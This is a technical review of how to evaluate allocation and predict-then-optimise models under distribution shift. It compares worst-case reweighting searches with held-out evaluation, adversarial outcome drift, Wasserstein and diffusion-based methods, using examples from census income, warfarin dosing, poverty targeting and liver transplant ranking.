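Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the study as of December 2026. Related work has moved towards training. *Robust Decision-Focused Learning via Worst-Case Regret Minimization* (2026), for example, proposes losses that train a model against its worst-case regret. A repeat would be fairly easy, since the code and data are public and the data cover every state for each year from 2014 to 2018. It could use larger samples from each state and report the losses before dividing them by the diagonal.

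## How does a worst-case search compare with held-out evaluation?

Held-out evaluation estimates a policy's average loss if the people it serves keep coming from the same population. A worst-case search estimates how high that average could go if the mix of people changed by a limited amount. The worst-case figure is hard to interpret without the held-out figure. A worst-case relative regret of 60% is alarming if the held-out figure is 15%, but it adds little information if the held-out figure is already 55%.

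For losses that belong to individuals, both numbers lie on one curve. Li and colleagues search over every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data. When α is 1, the only such subpopulation is everybody, and the worst-case loss is the ordinary average. As α shrinks, the worst-case loss can only stay the same or rise. If the loss is never negative, it also has a ceiling, because the worst-off people can't account for more than the total:

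worst-case loss ≤ average loss / α

If losses are never negative, the average loss on the worst 5% of people is between one and twenty times the overall average, depending on how the model's errors are distributed. For example, suppose two classifiers both have a held-out error rate of 10%. The first is wrong on 10% of people in every group, while the second is wrong on 55% of a group that makes up a tenth of the population and on 5% of everyone else. On the worst group of that size, the first has an error rate of 10% and the second 55%.

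For an allocation policy, held-out evaluation corresponds to the end of the curve where the radius is zero, both within and across instances. The search by Ren and colleagues resamples people even at that radius, so an evaluator should report both the search's value there and the held-out loss. Otherwise, some of the apparent damage from a shift may come from the resampling.

### When the two tests choose different models

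Li and colleagues provide the best direct evidence that the choice of test matters, although their study concerns prediction rather than allocation. They compared four neural networks that sort satellite images into 62 kinds of building and land use. The training images and the 11,483 held-out images date from 2003 to 2013. They also tested the networks on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

Two of the networks use the DenseNet design. The ERM version is trained to minimise average loss, and the IRM version adds a penalty meant to make it rely on patterns that hold across settings. DPN-68 uses a different design. CLIP WiSE-FT starts from CLIP, which was already trained on 400 million image-text pairs.

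| Model | Held-out loss | Held-out accuracy | Later loss | Later accuracy | Later accuracy, Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 61% | 2.84 | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 61% | 3.50 | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 59% | 2.94 | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 61% | 3.55 | 53% | 31% |

DenseNet IRM had clearly the lowest cross-entropy loss on the held-out images. Li and colleagues then estimated the loss on the worst subpopulations, defined by the information attached to each image, such as its location and cloud cover. CLIP WiSE-FT had the lowest loss on these, by a margin that grew as the subpopulations got smaller. On the later images, it also had the lowest loss and the highest accuracy, both overall and in Africa, where all four models did worst. Its loss rose by only 0.06 from the held-out images to the later ones, while the other models' losses rose by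 0.50 to 0.80.

Held-out evaluation did better than it first appears. DenseNet IRM, the model with the lowest held-out loss, had the second-lowest loss on the later images, only 0.10 above the lowest. A developer who used held-out accuracy instead would have rejected DenseNet IRM, which scored lowest. The other three models tied on held-out accuracy, and the worst-case test correctly chose among them.

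This evidence comes from only one dataset and four models. The researchers also included CLIP because earlier work had found it robust, and they picked a version whose held-out accuracy matched the others. They had good reason to expect the result, so it is weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction about models they knew nothing about.

### When they agree on the model but not on the danger

In their other experiment, Li and colleagues predicted doses of warfarin, a blood thinner for which the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. They used data on 4,788 patients whose doctors had found the right dose by trial and error. An earlier study had found that, measured by average error, a simple linear model predicted doses as well as more complicated ones. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether this still held for the patients whose doses each model predicted worst.

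Two linear models performed about as well as two based on decision trees, even on the worst 5% of patients. A hospital would have chosen the same model using either worst-case search or held-out evaluation.

Every model had a much higher loss on the worst 5% of patients, up to six times the average. At six times the average, these patients account for 30% of the total loss. The loss is the squared error in the square root of the dose, so a sixfold loss means a typical error about 2.4 times as large on the square-root scale. The held-out average doesn't show this concentration, which matters to a doctor deciding how closely to monitor patients on a predicted dose.

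Li and colleagues defined subpopulations by all of a patient's recorded features, a choice they describe as extra conservative. Defining them by age and race alone would have given a smaller multiple. Warfarin patients also don't compete for doses, so the sixfold figure doesn't measure regret when people share a limited resource.

### The missing baseline in the census study

Ren and colleagues do not report the ratio of worst-case to held-out decision loss on the census data. In the text, they compare worst cases only with each other, and neither the matrices nor the other figures show the loss on the unshifted data.

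The published percentages are hard to interpret without the loss on the original data as a baseline. For models trained with cross-entropy to predict income above $50,000, the cross-entropy search found a population whose top-k loss was 85% of the worst case. If the loss on the original data was already 80% of the worst case, the search found only a quarter of the possible increase, and evaluating on the original data alone would have given nearly the same loss. If the original loss was 20% of the worst case, the same search found about four-fifths of the possible increase.

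The smallest entry in a column can't replace the baseline either, because a search that targets the wrong loss can return a population on which the policy does better than on the original data, as in the three-person example.

The census study therefore doesn't show how much worse the worst populations were than the original one, or whether the search would ever have changed which of two models an evaluator preferred, as it did for the satellite images. Computing the missing score for the original population would take little computation, because it needs no search, only the same scoring step with every probability left at its observed value.

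### Why a worst-case estimate is less precise

A worst-case estimate needs more data than an average to be equally precise. With 1,000 held-out people, the average loss uses data from all 1,000, while the loss of the worst 5% uses data from only 50. If losses vary about as much among those 50 as among everybody, the standard error is √20, or about 4.5, times as large. Matching the precision of the average would take 20,000 people. The finite-sample bounds that Li and colleagues prove widen even faster, in proportion to 1/α, where α is the fraction of people in the worst-off group, so they are twenty times as wide for the worst 5% as for the whole population.

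Noise also biases the worst-case estimate upward. Suppose 20 clinics each supply 50 records, and a model's true error rate is 20% in all of them. By chance, the clinic with the most errors will have an observed error rate of about 31% on average. An evaluator who reports that clinic as the worst 5% of the data would be reporting a difference between clinics that doesn't exist. With 500 records from each clinic, the highest observed rate would still be about 23% on average.

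An evaluator who uses the same data to choose the worst group and to measure its loss will tend to overestimate that loss. An average over all the data doesn't have this bias, because no group is selected for its high loss. The bias is largest when the search can choose among many small groups, which is also when searching is most useful compared with checking a few groups by hand.

### The two-stage debiased estimator

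Li and colleagues reduce this bias by separating the choice from the measurement. Their method works on individual losses and has two stages:

1. **Predict the loss.** On one part of the data, fit a second model that predicts the first model's loss from the characteristics that define subpopulations, such as age and race.
2. **Measure the tail.** On the other part, find the people with the highest predicted losses, up to a share α, and average those predictions. Then correct the result with the losses that these people actually had.

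The correction is the important step. Write μ̂(Z) for the predicted loss of a person with characteristics Z, and ℓ for the actual loss. The estimate is

average of μ̂(Z) over the predicted worst α + (1/α) × average of [ℓ − μ̂(Z)], counting only people in the predicted worst α

The second average covers everyone in the measuring part and counts people outside the tail as zero, so dividing it by α gives the average within the tail.

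Suppose the second part has 1,000 people and α is 5%. The 50 people with the highest predicted losses have an average predicted loss of 0.42, but their actual losses average only 0.30. The correction subtracts the difference of 0.12, lowering the estimate from 0.42 to 0.30. If the second model had underestimated the losses and predicted an average of 0.25, the correction would have added 0.05.

The method then rotates the roles of the parts so that no data is wasted. With five parts, it fits the second model on four and measures on the fifth, repeats this until it has measured on each part once, and averages the five results. Statisticians call this cross-fitting.

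A poor second model can still pick the wrong 50 people. But any 5% of the population has an average loss no higher than that of the true worst 5%, so a mistaken choice can only make the estimate too low, apart from sampling noise and small errors in where the cut-off falls. This tendency to miss part of the problem is milder than the tendency to raise false alarms that it replaces.

Li and colleagues prove that the error of the corrected estimate halves when the data quadruple, which is the usual rate, even if the second model learns more slowly. They tested the two-stage approach in a simulation where a model was sure to do badly on a rare group. As the sample grew from 1,000 to 256,000, the estimates approached the true worst-case loss of 0.647.

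The method doesn't transfer directly to allocation, because a person has no decision loss of their own for the second model to predict, but an evaluator could still split the data. They could run the search on half the recorded people, fit a model that predicts the resulting weights from people's features, and use it to assign weights to the other half. Groups drawn from the other half using those weights would then give the loss on people who weren't used in the search. This would need more than the 40 people per state that the census study used.

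### New groups made of the same people

Ren and colleagues scored each worst-case population on newly drawn groups, which removes the bias due to the particular groups sampled during the search. But the new groups contain the same 40 people from each state, with the weights the search had chosen for them, so the reported losses may reflect quirks of those people as well as weaknesses of the model.

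An extreme case shows how much this could matter. Suppose a state's 40 people each have a 50% chance of needing help, whatever the model predicts, and there are ten places. The model is useless, so about half the places go to people who don't need them, and relative regret is about 50%. At the radius the study probably used, the search can put all the weight on 14 people. It picks seven with high predictions who happen not to need help and seven with lower predictions who happen to need it. In nearly every group drawn from these 14, all ten places go to people who don't need help, so relative regret is close to 100%.

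If new people with the same features replace the 14, each again has a 50% chance of need, and relative regret falls back to about 50%. So no change in the mix of features has made the policy worse.

The search treats each person's outcome as part of the person, so its uncertainty set includes populations in which people with high predictions have stopped needing help. The higher figure, 100%, is defensible if the evaluator wants to cover such changes, but it is far too high if the evaluator only wants to know what happens when different kinds of people arrive.

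The loss the search finds is a lower bound on the worst case only for the 40 recorded people. It could overestimate or underestimate the worst case for the state they came from.

The paper does not report whether the 40 people were also in the models' training data, but such an overlap would matter less. If each model was trained only on its own state's records, an overlap could affect only one of the 50 states on which the model was tested, and it would make the model look better there. The larger problem is easy to remedy because the census survey contains far more than 40 people in every state. A second sample would show how much of the worst-case loss remains.

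### Tests that imitate a particular change

An evaluator who knows what is likely to change can test for that change directly. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues did this for medical image classifiers in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026). They trained a generative model to redraw an X-ray as if it came from another make of scanner, or from a patient of the other recorded sex, while keeping the anatomy much the same. They then ran classifiers on the redrawn images and compared the change in performance with the change on real images from such scanners or patients.

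For chest X-rays, the task was to detect pneumonia, scored by average precision, which is high when a model ranks patients with pneumonia above the rest. The redrawn images gave the right direction of change in 83% of cases when recorded sex changed, and in every case when the scanner or both changed. For mammograms, the direction was right in 96% of cases, but the test understated the size of the drops.

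Simpler stress tests, which alter an image's brightness, contrast or sharpness, were much worse at predicting the real changes. When the scanner changed, the correlation between the predicted and real changes was 0.93 for the redrawn images and 0.30 for the best simple alteration. For recorded sex, the correlations were 0.85 and about 0.47.

In one of these tests, the models did better on the new scanner's images than on their own held-out ones, and results on the redrawn images showed this improvement too. A worst-case search could not have shown an improvement, because the uncertainty set always includes the original population, so the highest loss in the set can't be below the original loss. Someone deciding whether to buy a new scanner needs to know how the models will perform on that scanner's images, and a worst case over many possible changes doesn't provide that information.

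The agreement partly reflects favourable conditions. The generative model had learned from images of both scanner types and both sexes, so the evaluator needs images from the new setting, though not their diagnoses. The researchers also matched the real comparison groups to the original patients, on pneumonia and age group for the X-rays and on breast density, which the models had to predict, for the mammograms. A real change of hospital would change these factors too. The many comparisons are also not independent, because the classifiers shared three designs and were tested on the same images.

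An allocation policy usually works with records, which are easier to alter than images, but it is harder to know what change to imitate. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) show how a mistake about the source of a change can spoil the test. In their example, a model predicts which users of a music service will cancel. If recorded activity falls, users may be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. Or a fault in the data system may have replaced some users' activity with zeros, even though their behaviour hasn't changed.

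Leest and colleagues simulated both and tried to estimate the model's new F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. One method reweighted older records until their features matched those of the new records. Another assumed that performance hadn't changed, as people do when they rely on an old held-out result.

| What changed | Error of reweighting | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.01 | 0.12 |
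| Half the activity records became zeros | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Reweighting was almost exact when behaviour changed, but worse than the old held-out result when the records broke, because it gave extra weight to people who really were inactive and likely to cancel. The first row somewhat overstates reweighting's accuracy, since the researchers simulated the change in behaviour by adding more copies of less active users, which is itself a form of reweighting.

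The same method gives allocation programmes an option between held-out evaluation and a worst-case search. An employment office that has the features of this year's applicants, but not yet their outcomes, can reweight last year's records to match and estimate regret for the new mix. Because it already knows who has applied, it doesn't have to guard against every population within a radius. The worst-case search is more useful earlier, when nobody knows who will apply.

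### What held-out evaluation missed in poverty targeting

Many countries decide which households get cash using proxy means tests, a type of allocation policy based on short surveys. In *Moving targets*, Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023) measured how the tests' accuracy changes over time, using national surveys from four African countries over ten years. With up-to-date data, the tests had an average error rate of 42.4%, counting both poor households left out and better-off households let in. The error rate rose by 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update.

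If a programme has exactly as many places as there are poor households, the share of poor households missed is the relative regret of a top-k policy. With 100,000 places, a fresh test would miss about 42,400 poor households, and a test that had gone five years without an update would miss about 50,900.

Programmes typically update their data every five to eight years, and in that time the number of errors grows by roughly a fifth to a third. An evaluation at the start can't detect this growth, but it does detect most of the problem, since most of the poor households missed after five years would also have been missed by a test with fresh data. For planning a budget, an error rate of 42.4% that rises by 1.7 points a year is probably more useful than a worst case.

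Aiken and colleagues also separated two causes. The model becomes outdated when the relationship between, say, roof quality and poverty changes, and a household's answers become outdated when it has another child or replaces its roof. Outdated answers did about three times as much damage as an outdated model. Held-out evaluation normally misses the effect of outdated answers because it compares each household's answers with its living standard at the same moment. A worst-case search on the same records starts with the same limitation.

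Some researchers acknowledge that their main results assume ideal timing. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, a study of cash transfers in Togo, tested its models on surveys from the same period as the training data and calls this a best-case scenario. The assumption was reasonable there, because the phone survey ended in October 2020 and the programme expanded the next month. The study ran separate tests with older data for programmes that can't move so quickly.

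A model's performance can fall for reasons other than its age, as a study from Haiti suggests. Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert (2024), in *Time Is (Not) Money*, trained a model to predict household wealth from phone records and tested it on the same 505 people more than two years later. The correlation between predicted and actual wealth fell from 0.438 to 0.366. The paper's summary attributes the fall to the model's age and describes the model as 15–30% worse than one trained on the newer data. But in the paper's results, the newer model had a lower correlation, 0.318.

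Wealth may have become harder to predict from phone records, perhaps because of the pandemic or because more people had switched to messaging apps. The comparison also favoured the old model because it was tested on the same people it was trained on. Barriga-Cabanillas and colleagues found a real drop, but retraining might not have fixed it.

### A deployed ranking that weakened

The African surveys and the Haitian phone records were used to simulate targeting, but in the United States a statistical model has set real priorities for donor livers since February 2002. The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) ranks patients on the waiting list by using blood tests to predict who will die soonest without a transplant. *Revision of MELD to Include Serum Albumin Improves Prediction of Mortality* reports that MELD was developed on a different population, patients having an operation to relieve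 pressure in the veins around the liver.

The review *Liver Transplantation as a Cornerstone Treatment for Acute-On-Chronic Liver Failure* describes an analysis of 120,156 people who joined the liver transplant waiting list between 2002 and 2016. MELD's c-statistic, the probability that it gives a higher score to a patient who dies than to one who survives, fell from 0.80 in 2002 to 0.71 in 2016.

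A ranking measure is closer to decision loss than accuracy is, but it counts every pair of patients on the list equally. Only pairs with one patient on each side of the cut-off for an available liver affect who gets one, so these numbers could overestimate or underestimate the damage to decisions.

The review's main explanation is that the patients changed. The causes of liver disease shifted, and doctors listed more people who were already very ill, including more with acute-on-chronic liver failure, a sudden collapse in someone with long-standing liver disease. In a study of 18,979 patients with this condition, a later version of the score markedly underestimated how many would die within 90 days.

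A worst-case search could plausibly have found this kind of change in advance. If the 2002 records included enough of these patients, the search could have given them more weight and shown the ranking getting worse. Held-out evaluation on the same records would have averaged them in with everyone else.

None of these drift studies ran a worst-case search, but the old records still exist, so an evaluator could test whether one would have found the shifts. The evaluator could search the first wave of an African household survey for the population with the highest regret, then check whether the households the search emphasised were the ones that the proxy means test misjudged in later waves. Checking only that later regret stayed below the worst case would prove little, because any sufficiently large search radius passes that test. A harder test would be whether the search ranks several models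 with similar held-out regret in the order of their later regret.

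## Which harmful shifts can reweighting the data not reach?

The search by Ren and colleagues only reweights people on record, so it can't add a kind of person, or a link between features and outcomes, that the records lack. For example, a search of the 2002 liver waiting list could have revealed MELD's later decline only if the list already included patients with acute-on-chronic liver failure.

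### What the records fix in advance

Widening the radius doesn't remove this limit, because it comes from the distance itself. Wen and Yang (2026) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* that it applies to the whole family of divergences that includes chi-squared.

The search can find no harmful shift even when one exists. Suppose that, among the recorded people, a model ranks everyone in need above everyone else. Any group drawn from those people then gets a perfect top-k allocation, so the worst-case regret is zero at every radius. A flexible model trained on only 40 people could achieve this by memorising them and still be useless for anyone new.

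Reweighting can make an outcome more or less common among similar people only if the records include some who had the outcome and some who didn't. If every recorded patient with a certain illness needed intensive care, reweighting can't show what happens when a new drug keeps half of patients with that illness out of intensive care.

The simplest remedy is to add records. Ren and colleagues allow the evaluator to add samples from the same population, and a hospital could also borrow records from another hospital or another year. Each added person starts with a nonzero probability, which the search can then raise. Adding records doesn't help with a change that hasn't happened anywhere yet, so the evaluator has to invent new outcomes, people or rules.

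### When the outcomes change

Johnson-Yu, Finocchiaro and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Predict-Then-Optimize Frameworks*, change the outcomes and leave the features alone. The policy first makes its decision z. An imagined adversary, who knows the decision and the true outcomes y, then adds the drift ε that does the most harm:

ε∗ = argmin f(z, y + ε), over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ r

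Here ‖ε‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and r is the adversary's budget. Johnson-Yu and colleagues call this adversarial label drift, where "label" is the machine-learning term for a recorded outcome.

For a top-k policy, the adversary's problem has an exact solution. Changing the outcomes of people who weren't served doesn't affect the programme's value, so the adversary lowers the outcomes of the k people who were by r/√k each, and the value falls by r√k. With ten places and a budget of r = 2, each served person's outcome falls by 0.63 and the total by 6.3. If outcomes have to stay at 0 or 1, the adversary can use the same budget to switch four of them from needing help to not needing it, and the value falls by 4.

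Johnson-Yu and colleagues define regret by comparing an allocation's value after outcomes drift with the best value possible under the original outcomes. Even a perfect prediction therefore has positive regret once outcomes drift. Elsewhere in this literature, regret is measured against the best allocation for the new outcomes.

Whether a policy can prepare for such drift differs between two examples, each with a single number to predict. In one, the value is 1 minus the squared error. If the true outcome is 10 and the budget is 3, the adversary can move the outcome anywhere from 7 to 13. A prediction of 10 then has a squared error of at most 9. A prediction of 9 is worse, because the adversary can move the outcome to 13 and make the squared error 16. The best prediction is therefore 10, the same as without drift.

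In the other example, the loss is larger when the prediction is too high than when it is too low by the same amount, say four times as large. If the prediction is 10 and the outcome falls to 7, the loss is now 4 × 3² = 36. If the prediction is 9, the worst-case loss is 16, whether the outcome falls to 7 (4 × 2²) or rises to 13 (4²). Aiming slightly low cuts the worst-case loss by more than half.

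### When can anticipating drift help?

Johnson-Yu and colleagues formalize this contrast. They call an objective defendable if some prediction other than the truth gives a better worst-case value. They prove that a defendable objective must be asymmetric around the optimal decision, meaning that some drifts of length r do more harm than others. Anticipating drift therefore can't help when all drifts of that length do equal harm.

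Asymmetry alone isn't enough to change the best policy. In the top-k problem, the most harmful drift has one direction, towards lower outcomes for the people served. But this drift lowers the value by r√k whichever k people the policy serves, so serving the k people with the highest original outcomes remains the best choice.

The theorem's proof also assumes that, for a fixed decision, the value never peaks between two lower values as the outcome varies. The squared-error example has such a peak, and the theorem's conclusion still holds there, but it can fail in other cases. Suppose a risky decision is worth 1 minus the squared drift, and a safe one is always worth 0.5. With a budget of 1, drifting the full amount in either direction reduces the risky decision's value to 0. The harm is symmetric, yet a planner who expects this drift does better with the safe decision. An evaluator shouldn't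 use the theorem to rule out the value of caution when safe options like this exist.

### Four simulated domains

Johnson-Yu and colleagues compared training a model for accuracy, training it for decision quality, and a robust version of each. At every training step, the robust versions find the drift that most harms the current decision, then train on the drifted outcomes. They averaged each result over 30 random seeds.

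The clearest benefit came in a simulated hospital that has to order overflow beds before knowing demand. The paper's formula gives an exact order a value of 0.93, an order three beds too large 0.90, and an order three beds too small 0.33. If demand could move by three beds either way, an order that matches the original demand has a worst-case value of 0.33, and adding three beds to that order raises the worst-case value to 0.84.

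Ordinary decision-focused training already learned to order extra beds. Adding the adversary improved decisions further at budgets of 3, 4 and 5, with p-values below 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.00001. These p-values suggest the improvements were unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure how large the improvements were.

In a top-k problem with one unit, the adversary mainly made results less variable between runs (p below 0.00001 at budgets from 0.5 to 2). The r√k formula may explain why it had little other effect. In both of these domains, ordinary decision-focused training did much better than robust training that optimized accuracy, so the choice of training loss mattered more than preparing for drift.

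The other two domains were choosing websites for advertisements and dividing money between stocks. Johnson-Yu and colleagues class both as symmetric and expected the four methods to perform alike. The methods performed nearly alike on the advertisements, with decision-focused training slightly ahead. The robust methods did better on the stocks, a result the researchers had not foreseen and attribute to models that can't fit the data perfectly.

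The stocks have a simpler explanation. The drift changes prices, and the worst drift reduces the value by r‖z‖, where z lists the share of money in each stock. Putting everything into one stock gives ‖z‖ = 1, while splitting it equally between four gives ‖z‖ = 0.5 and halves the loss. Spreading the money can therefore help even when the model fits perfectly, so the objective is asymmetric by the theorem's definition.

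Adversarial drift reaches changes that reweighting can't, such as the new drug that keeps patients out of intensive care. It can also come with stronger guarantees. The top-k formula is exact, and Johnson-Yu and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret for any prediction:

regret ≤ 2L × (distance between prediction and truth) + L × r

where L limits how fast the objective can change as outcomes change. Reweighting searches usually provide only a lower bound on the worst case.

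These shifts are less plausible than those from reweighting, because the adversary changes the outcomes of exactly the people the policy served, and nothing requires similar people to change in similar ways. A real drug would affect patients with the same illness alike, whether or not the policy served them. The drift budget also applies to each instance separately, so every instance can suffer its own worst drift at once. For complicated objectives, the worst drift can no longer be solved for exactly, so Johnson-Yu and colleagues search for it by gradient descent from several starting points.

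### Moving people instead of reweighting them

If the new patients differ in their features, the evaluator needs a distance that stays finite even when some of those features are absent from the original data. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the members of one population must move, at minimum, to turn it into another. In the version based on squared distance, moving a share s of the population by a distance d adds s × d² to the square of the Wasserstein distance. Suppose a department has never had a patient over 80, and in the new population 5% of patients are 82 instead of 78. The squared distance is 0.05 × 4² = 0.8, so the Wasserstein distance is about 0.9 years. The chi-squared divergence for the same change is infinite because the original data contains no 82-year-olds.

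*Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (Monteiro and Loubes, 2026) uses the Wasserstein distance to test models whose inner workings the evaluator can't see. The evaluator chooses a new average for some feature, and the method finds the nearest population with that average. For a simple average, this means adding the same amount to everyone's value, so raising the average age by five years makes everyone five years older.

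One test used census records of 48,842 people and models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. As the average age increased, the share of people predicted to have high incomes rose, peaking when the average was close to 50. A method that only reweighted the existing records did not show this peak. Changing age or education altered up to nearly 10% of the predictions. In a separate test on pictures of clothes, brightening them changed almost 20% of the predicted labels, while darkening them had little effect.

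Monteiro and Loubes's figures measure how predictions change, not whether they become worse, because nobody knows what the invented older people would have earned. To measure decision loss, an evaluator has to supply outcomes, for example by assuming that everyone keeps the outcome in their original record. The method also looks for the nearest population with a given average, which may not be the most harmful one.

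A shift can change a model's predictions without changing who receives the resource. Suppose a logistic regression ranks patients, with age as one of its terms. Making everyone five years older adds the same amount to every patient's log-odds. Many predictions may cross the 0.5 threshold, but the order stays the same, so a top-k policy serves the same people.

The shift is also less realistic than its small distance suggests. Adding years to everyone preserves the correlations between features, but it turns a 17-year-old student into a 27-year-old with the same schooling and job. At the strongest setting, the average age rises to one that only about 5% of people in the data exceed, and the oldest people become much older than anyone in the data.

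A true worst-case search in this geometry lets different people move by different amounts. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) explains that each move should raise the loss by enough to justify its distance. *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (2025) trains a model to make such moves, proves that the method converges under certain regularity conditions, and tests it on synthetic and image data. These methods are hard to apply to allocation losses. A top-k loss changes only when two people swap places, so the search gets no signal about which way to move most people. Near the cut-off, a tiny move can cause a wrong decision.

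### Searching the settings of a diffusion model

According to Wen and Yang, reweighting methods are easy to solve but only cover cases already in the data. Wasserstein methods can include new cases, but they are hard to solve without simplifications that let in unrealistic populations. Wen and Yang instead search the settings of a generative model that has learned what realistic data look like. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) contains an earlier version of this idea, and *3D-Learning* (Wen, Fan and Yang, 2026) applies it to predict-then-optimise problems.

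The method uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise added to real examples. It can then generate new examples by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. The score-matching loss, J(θ), measures how badly a model with settings θ removes noise from the training data. The uncertainty set contains every population the model can generate with J(θ) at or below a budget ε.

The inner search works like this:

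1. **Learn the data.** Train the diffusion model on the original examples, each of which includes both features and outcomes.
2. **Generate and score.** Produce new examples, run the predictor and the optimiser on each, and record the cost of the decision.
3. **Favour costly examples.** Adjust the settings so that examples with costly decisions become more likely. A method from reinforcement learning called proximal policy optimisation limits the gain from each adjustment. To save time, the search changes only the last 10 of the 500 noise-removal steps.
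4. **Enforce the budget.** Subtract a penalty of α × J(θ) from the objective. Raise α if J(θ) exceeds ε, and lower it if there is room to spare.
5. **Repeat.** After several rounds, use the adjusted model to generate the worst-case population.

Like the search by Ren and colleagues, this one needs only the cost of each sampled decision, so the optimiser can remain a black box. But it adjusts a neural network that can produce people who aren't in the recorded data, whereas the earlier search adjusts only the probabilities of 40 recorded people.

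Wen and colleagues argue that the budget keeps the samples realistic, citing a result that a low J(θ) limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original population to the generated one. Reweighting methods use the divergence in the opposite direction. The divergence from original to generated stays finite when the generated population contains cases absent from the original.

However, this divergence gives weak protection against absurd cases. It penalises a generated population for leaving out kinds of people who are in the data, but hardly for what it adds. If a population is 90% original data and 10% new cases, the divergence is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105, whether the new cases are slightly older patients or patients aged 900. The bound also contains a constant that the budget doesn't control. Realism therefore depends mainly on what the diffusion model learned at the start and on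 how little the search changes it.

### Results on computing power for language models

Wen and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of a service that runs large language models, using real demand records but assumed figures for capacity, energy use and service quality. The operator must reserve computing capacity for each period before knowing how many tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) users will need. Too little capacity worsens the service, and too much wastes energy. They trained all the predictors on 751 sequences of demand from a Microsoft Azure conversation service in 2023, then tested them on other sequences from that service, as well as data from 2024 and from a service for writing code.

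The table gives relative regret. The second column shows ordinary decision-focused training. The third adds a worst-case search based on reweighting, and the fourth adds one based on Wasserstein distance.

| Test data | Decision-focused | Reweighting | Wasserstein | 3D-Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, 2023 | 13.0% | 8.0% | 6.8% | 5.2% |
| Conversations, 2024 | 10.0% | 6.0% | 8.3% | 2.8% |
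| Code, 2023 | 39.9% | 29.7% | 30.9% | 22.1% |
| Code, 2024 | 61.0% | 45.6% | 62.7% | 27.8% |
| Code, both years | 68.3% | 50.7% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Average of all seven tests | 36.3% | 26.1% | 33.5% | 16.4% |

3D-Learning had the lowest regret on every test, including two further mixtures that are included in the table only as part of the average. The Wasserstein method did slightly worse than ordinary training on the 2024 code data. Setting 5% of the training values to zero, a common way to add variety, lowered the average regret to 27.7%, almost as low as the reweighting search's.

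These large improvements may not come entirely from the worst-case search. Compared with ordinary training, 3D-Learning cut regret by 60% on the 2023 conversations, where there was almost no shift, and by 54% on the most difficult test. Since it helped about as much with almost no shift, the method may simply be a better way to train on 751 sequences. Training on samples from the unaltered diffusion model would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. Letting the search change 15 noise-removal steps instead of 5 lowered average regret from 18.9% to 15.5%, which is some evidence that the search itself contributes.

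The results on the mixed code data call for some caution. Every method had a higher relative regret on the mixture than on either year alone, which can't happen if the mixture simply combines the two datasets. It may include only some of the sequences from each year, or join them in another way.

Distance from the training data was also a poor predictor of harm. The 2024 conversations and the 2024 code were almost equally far from the training data by Wasserstein distance (0.096 and 0.101), but 3D-Learning's regret was 2.8% on the conversations and 27.8% on the code.

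The diffusion model generates outcomes along with features, which moving recorded people does not, so an evaluator can compute decision loss. But those outcomes are predictions about cases that nobody has observed. The radius is also harder to interpret, because the same ε can mean different things for different datasets and models. Wen and Yang prove that the inner search in a closely related method converges, but their guarantee covers only finding the worst population the generator can produce, which may not be the worst one a programme might meet.

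The computing requirements for training are moderate, at about 4,900 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 2,100, and 6.8 gigabytes of its memory instead of less than 0.04. Data would be a bigger obstacle for an allocation programme, because a diffusion model can't learn what realistic people look like from 40 records per state. The computing example also has no competition between people, because each period's capacity is a separate decision. A search over allocation groups would need to generate individuals and then draw groups from them, as in the two-level model.

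### When the budget or the rules change

All the methods so far keep the optimiser fixed, but the set of permitted allocations, Φ, can change even when the people and their outcomes stay the same. For example, a programme may lose half its funding, or a new law may cap how much any district receives.

A model can do well under one budget and badly under another. Suppose it ranks four people whose actual benefits, from first to last, are 10, 4, 6 and 8. With one place, the policy serves the right person, so the regret is zero. With two places, it achieves a total benefit of 14 when 18 was possible, a regret of 4. With four places, it serves everyone, so the regret is zero again.

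Xu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Identification in Predict-Then-Optimize Learning*, examine why training for decisions can leave this kind of weakness. They study SPO+, the loss that Elmachtoub and Grigas designed as a practical substitute for regret, on cost-minimisation problems. In their simplest example, a decision-maker chooses a quantity between −½ and ½ of something whose unit cost is always between 1 and 2. Because the cost is positive, −½ is always the best choice. The average cost is 1.5, but every prediction of 1 or more has an SPO+ loss of zero, so a model that predicts 1,000 gets the same score as one that predicts 1.5.

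The difference between the two predictions doesn't matter until the rules change. Suppose the decision-maker must now buy one unit of either this item or another with a known cost of 3. The model that predicts 1.5 leads them to buy the cheaper item, but the model that predicts 1,000 leads them to buy the more expensive one. No reweighting of data from the old problem would reveal this difference in decisions.

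Xu and colleagues prove exactly when SPO+ avoids this ambiguity, for costs distributed symmetrically around their average. For every change Δ to the prediction that could affect a decision, adding 2Δ to the true costs must have a positive probability of making the original best decision suboptimal. If this condition holds, the average cost is the only prediction that minimises the SPO+ loss, apart from predictions that differ from it in ways that can never affect a decision under the old rules. If it fails for even one Δ, other predictions do equally well.

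In the example, adding to a cost between 1 and 2 leaves it positive, so the decision never changes and the condition fails. If costs ranged evenly from −1 to 4, the average would still be 1.5, but any change to the prediction would correspond to a change in some decisions, so the condition would hold.

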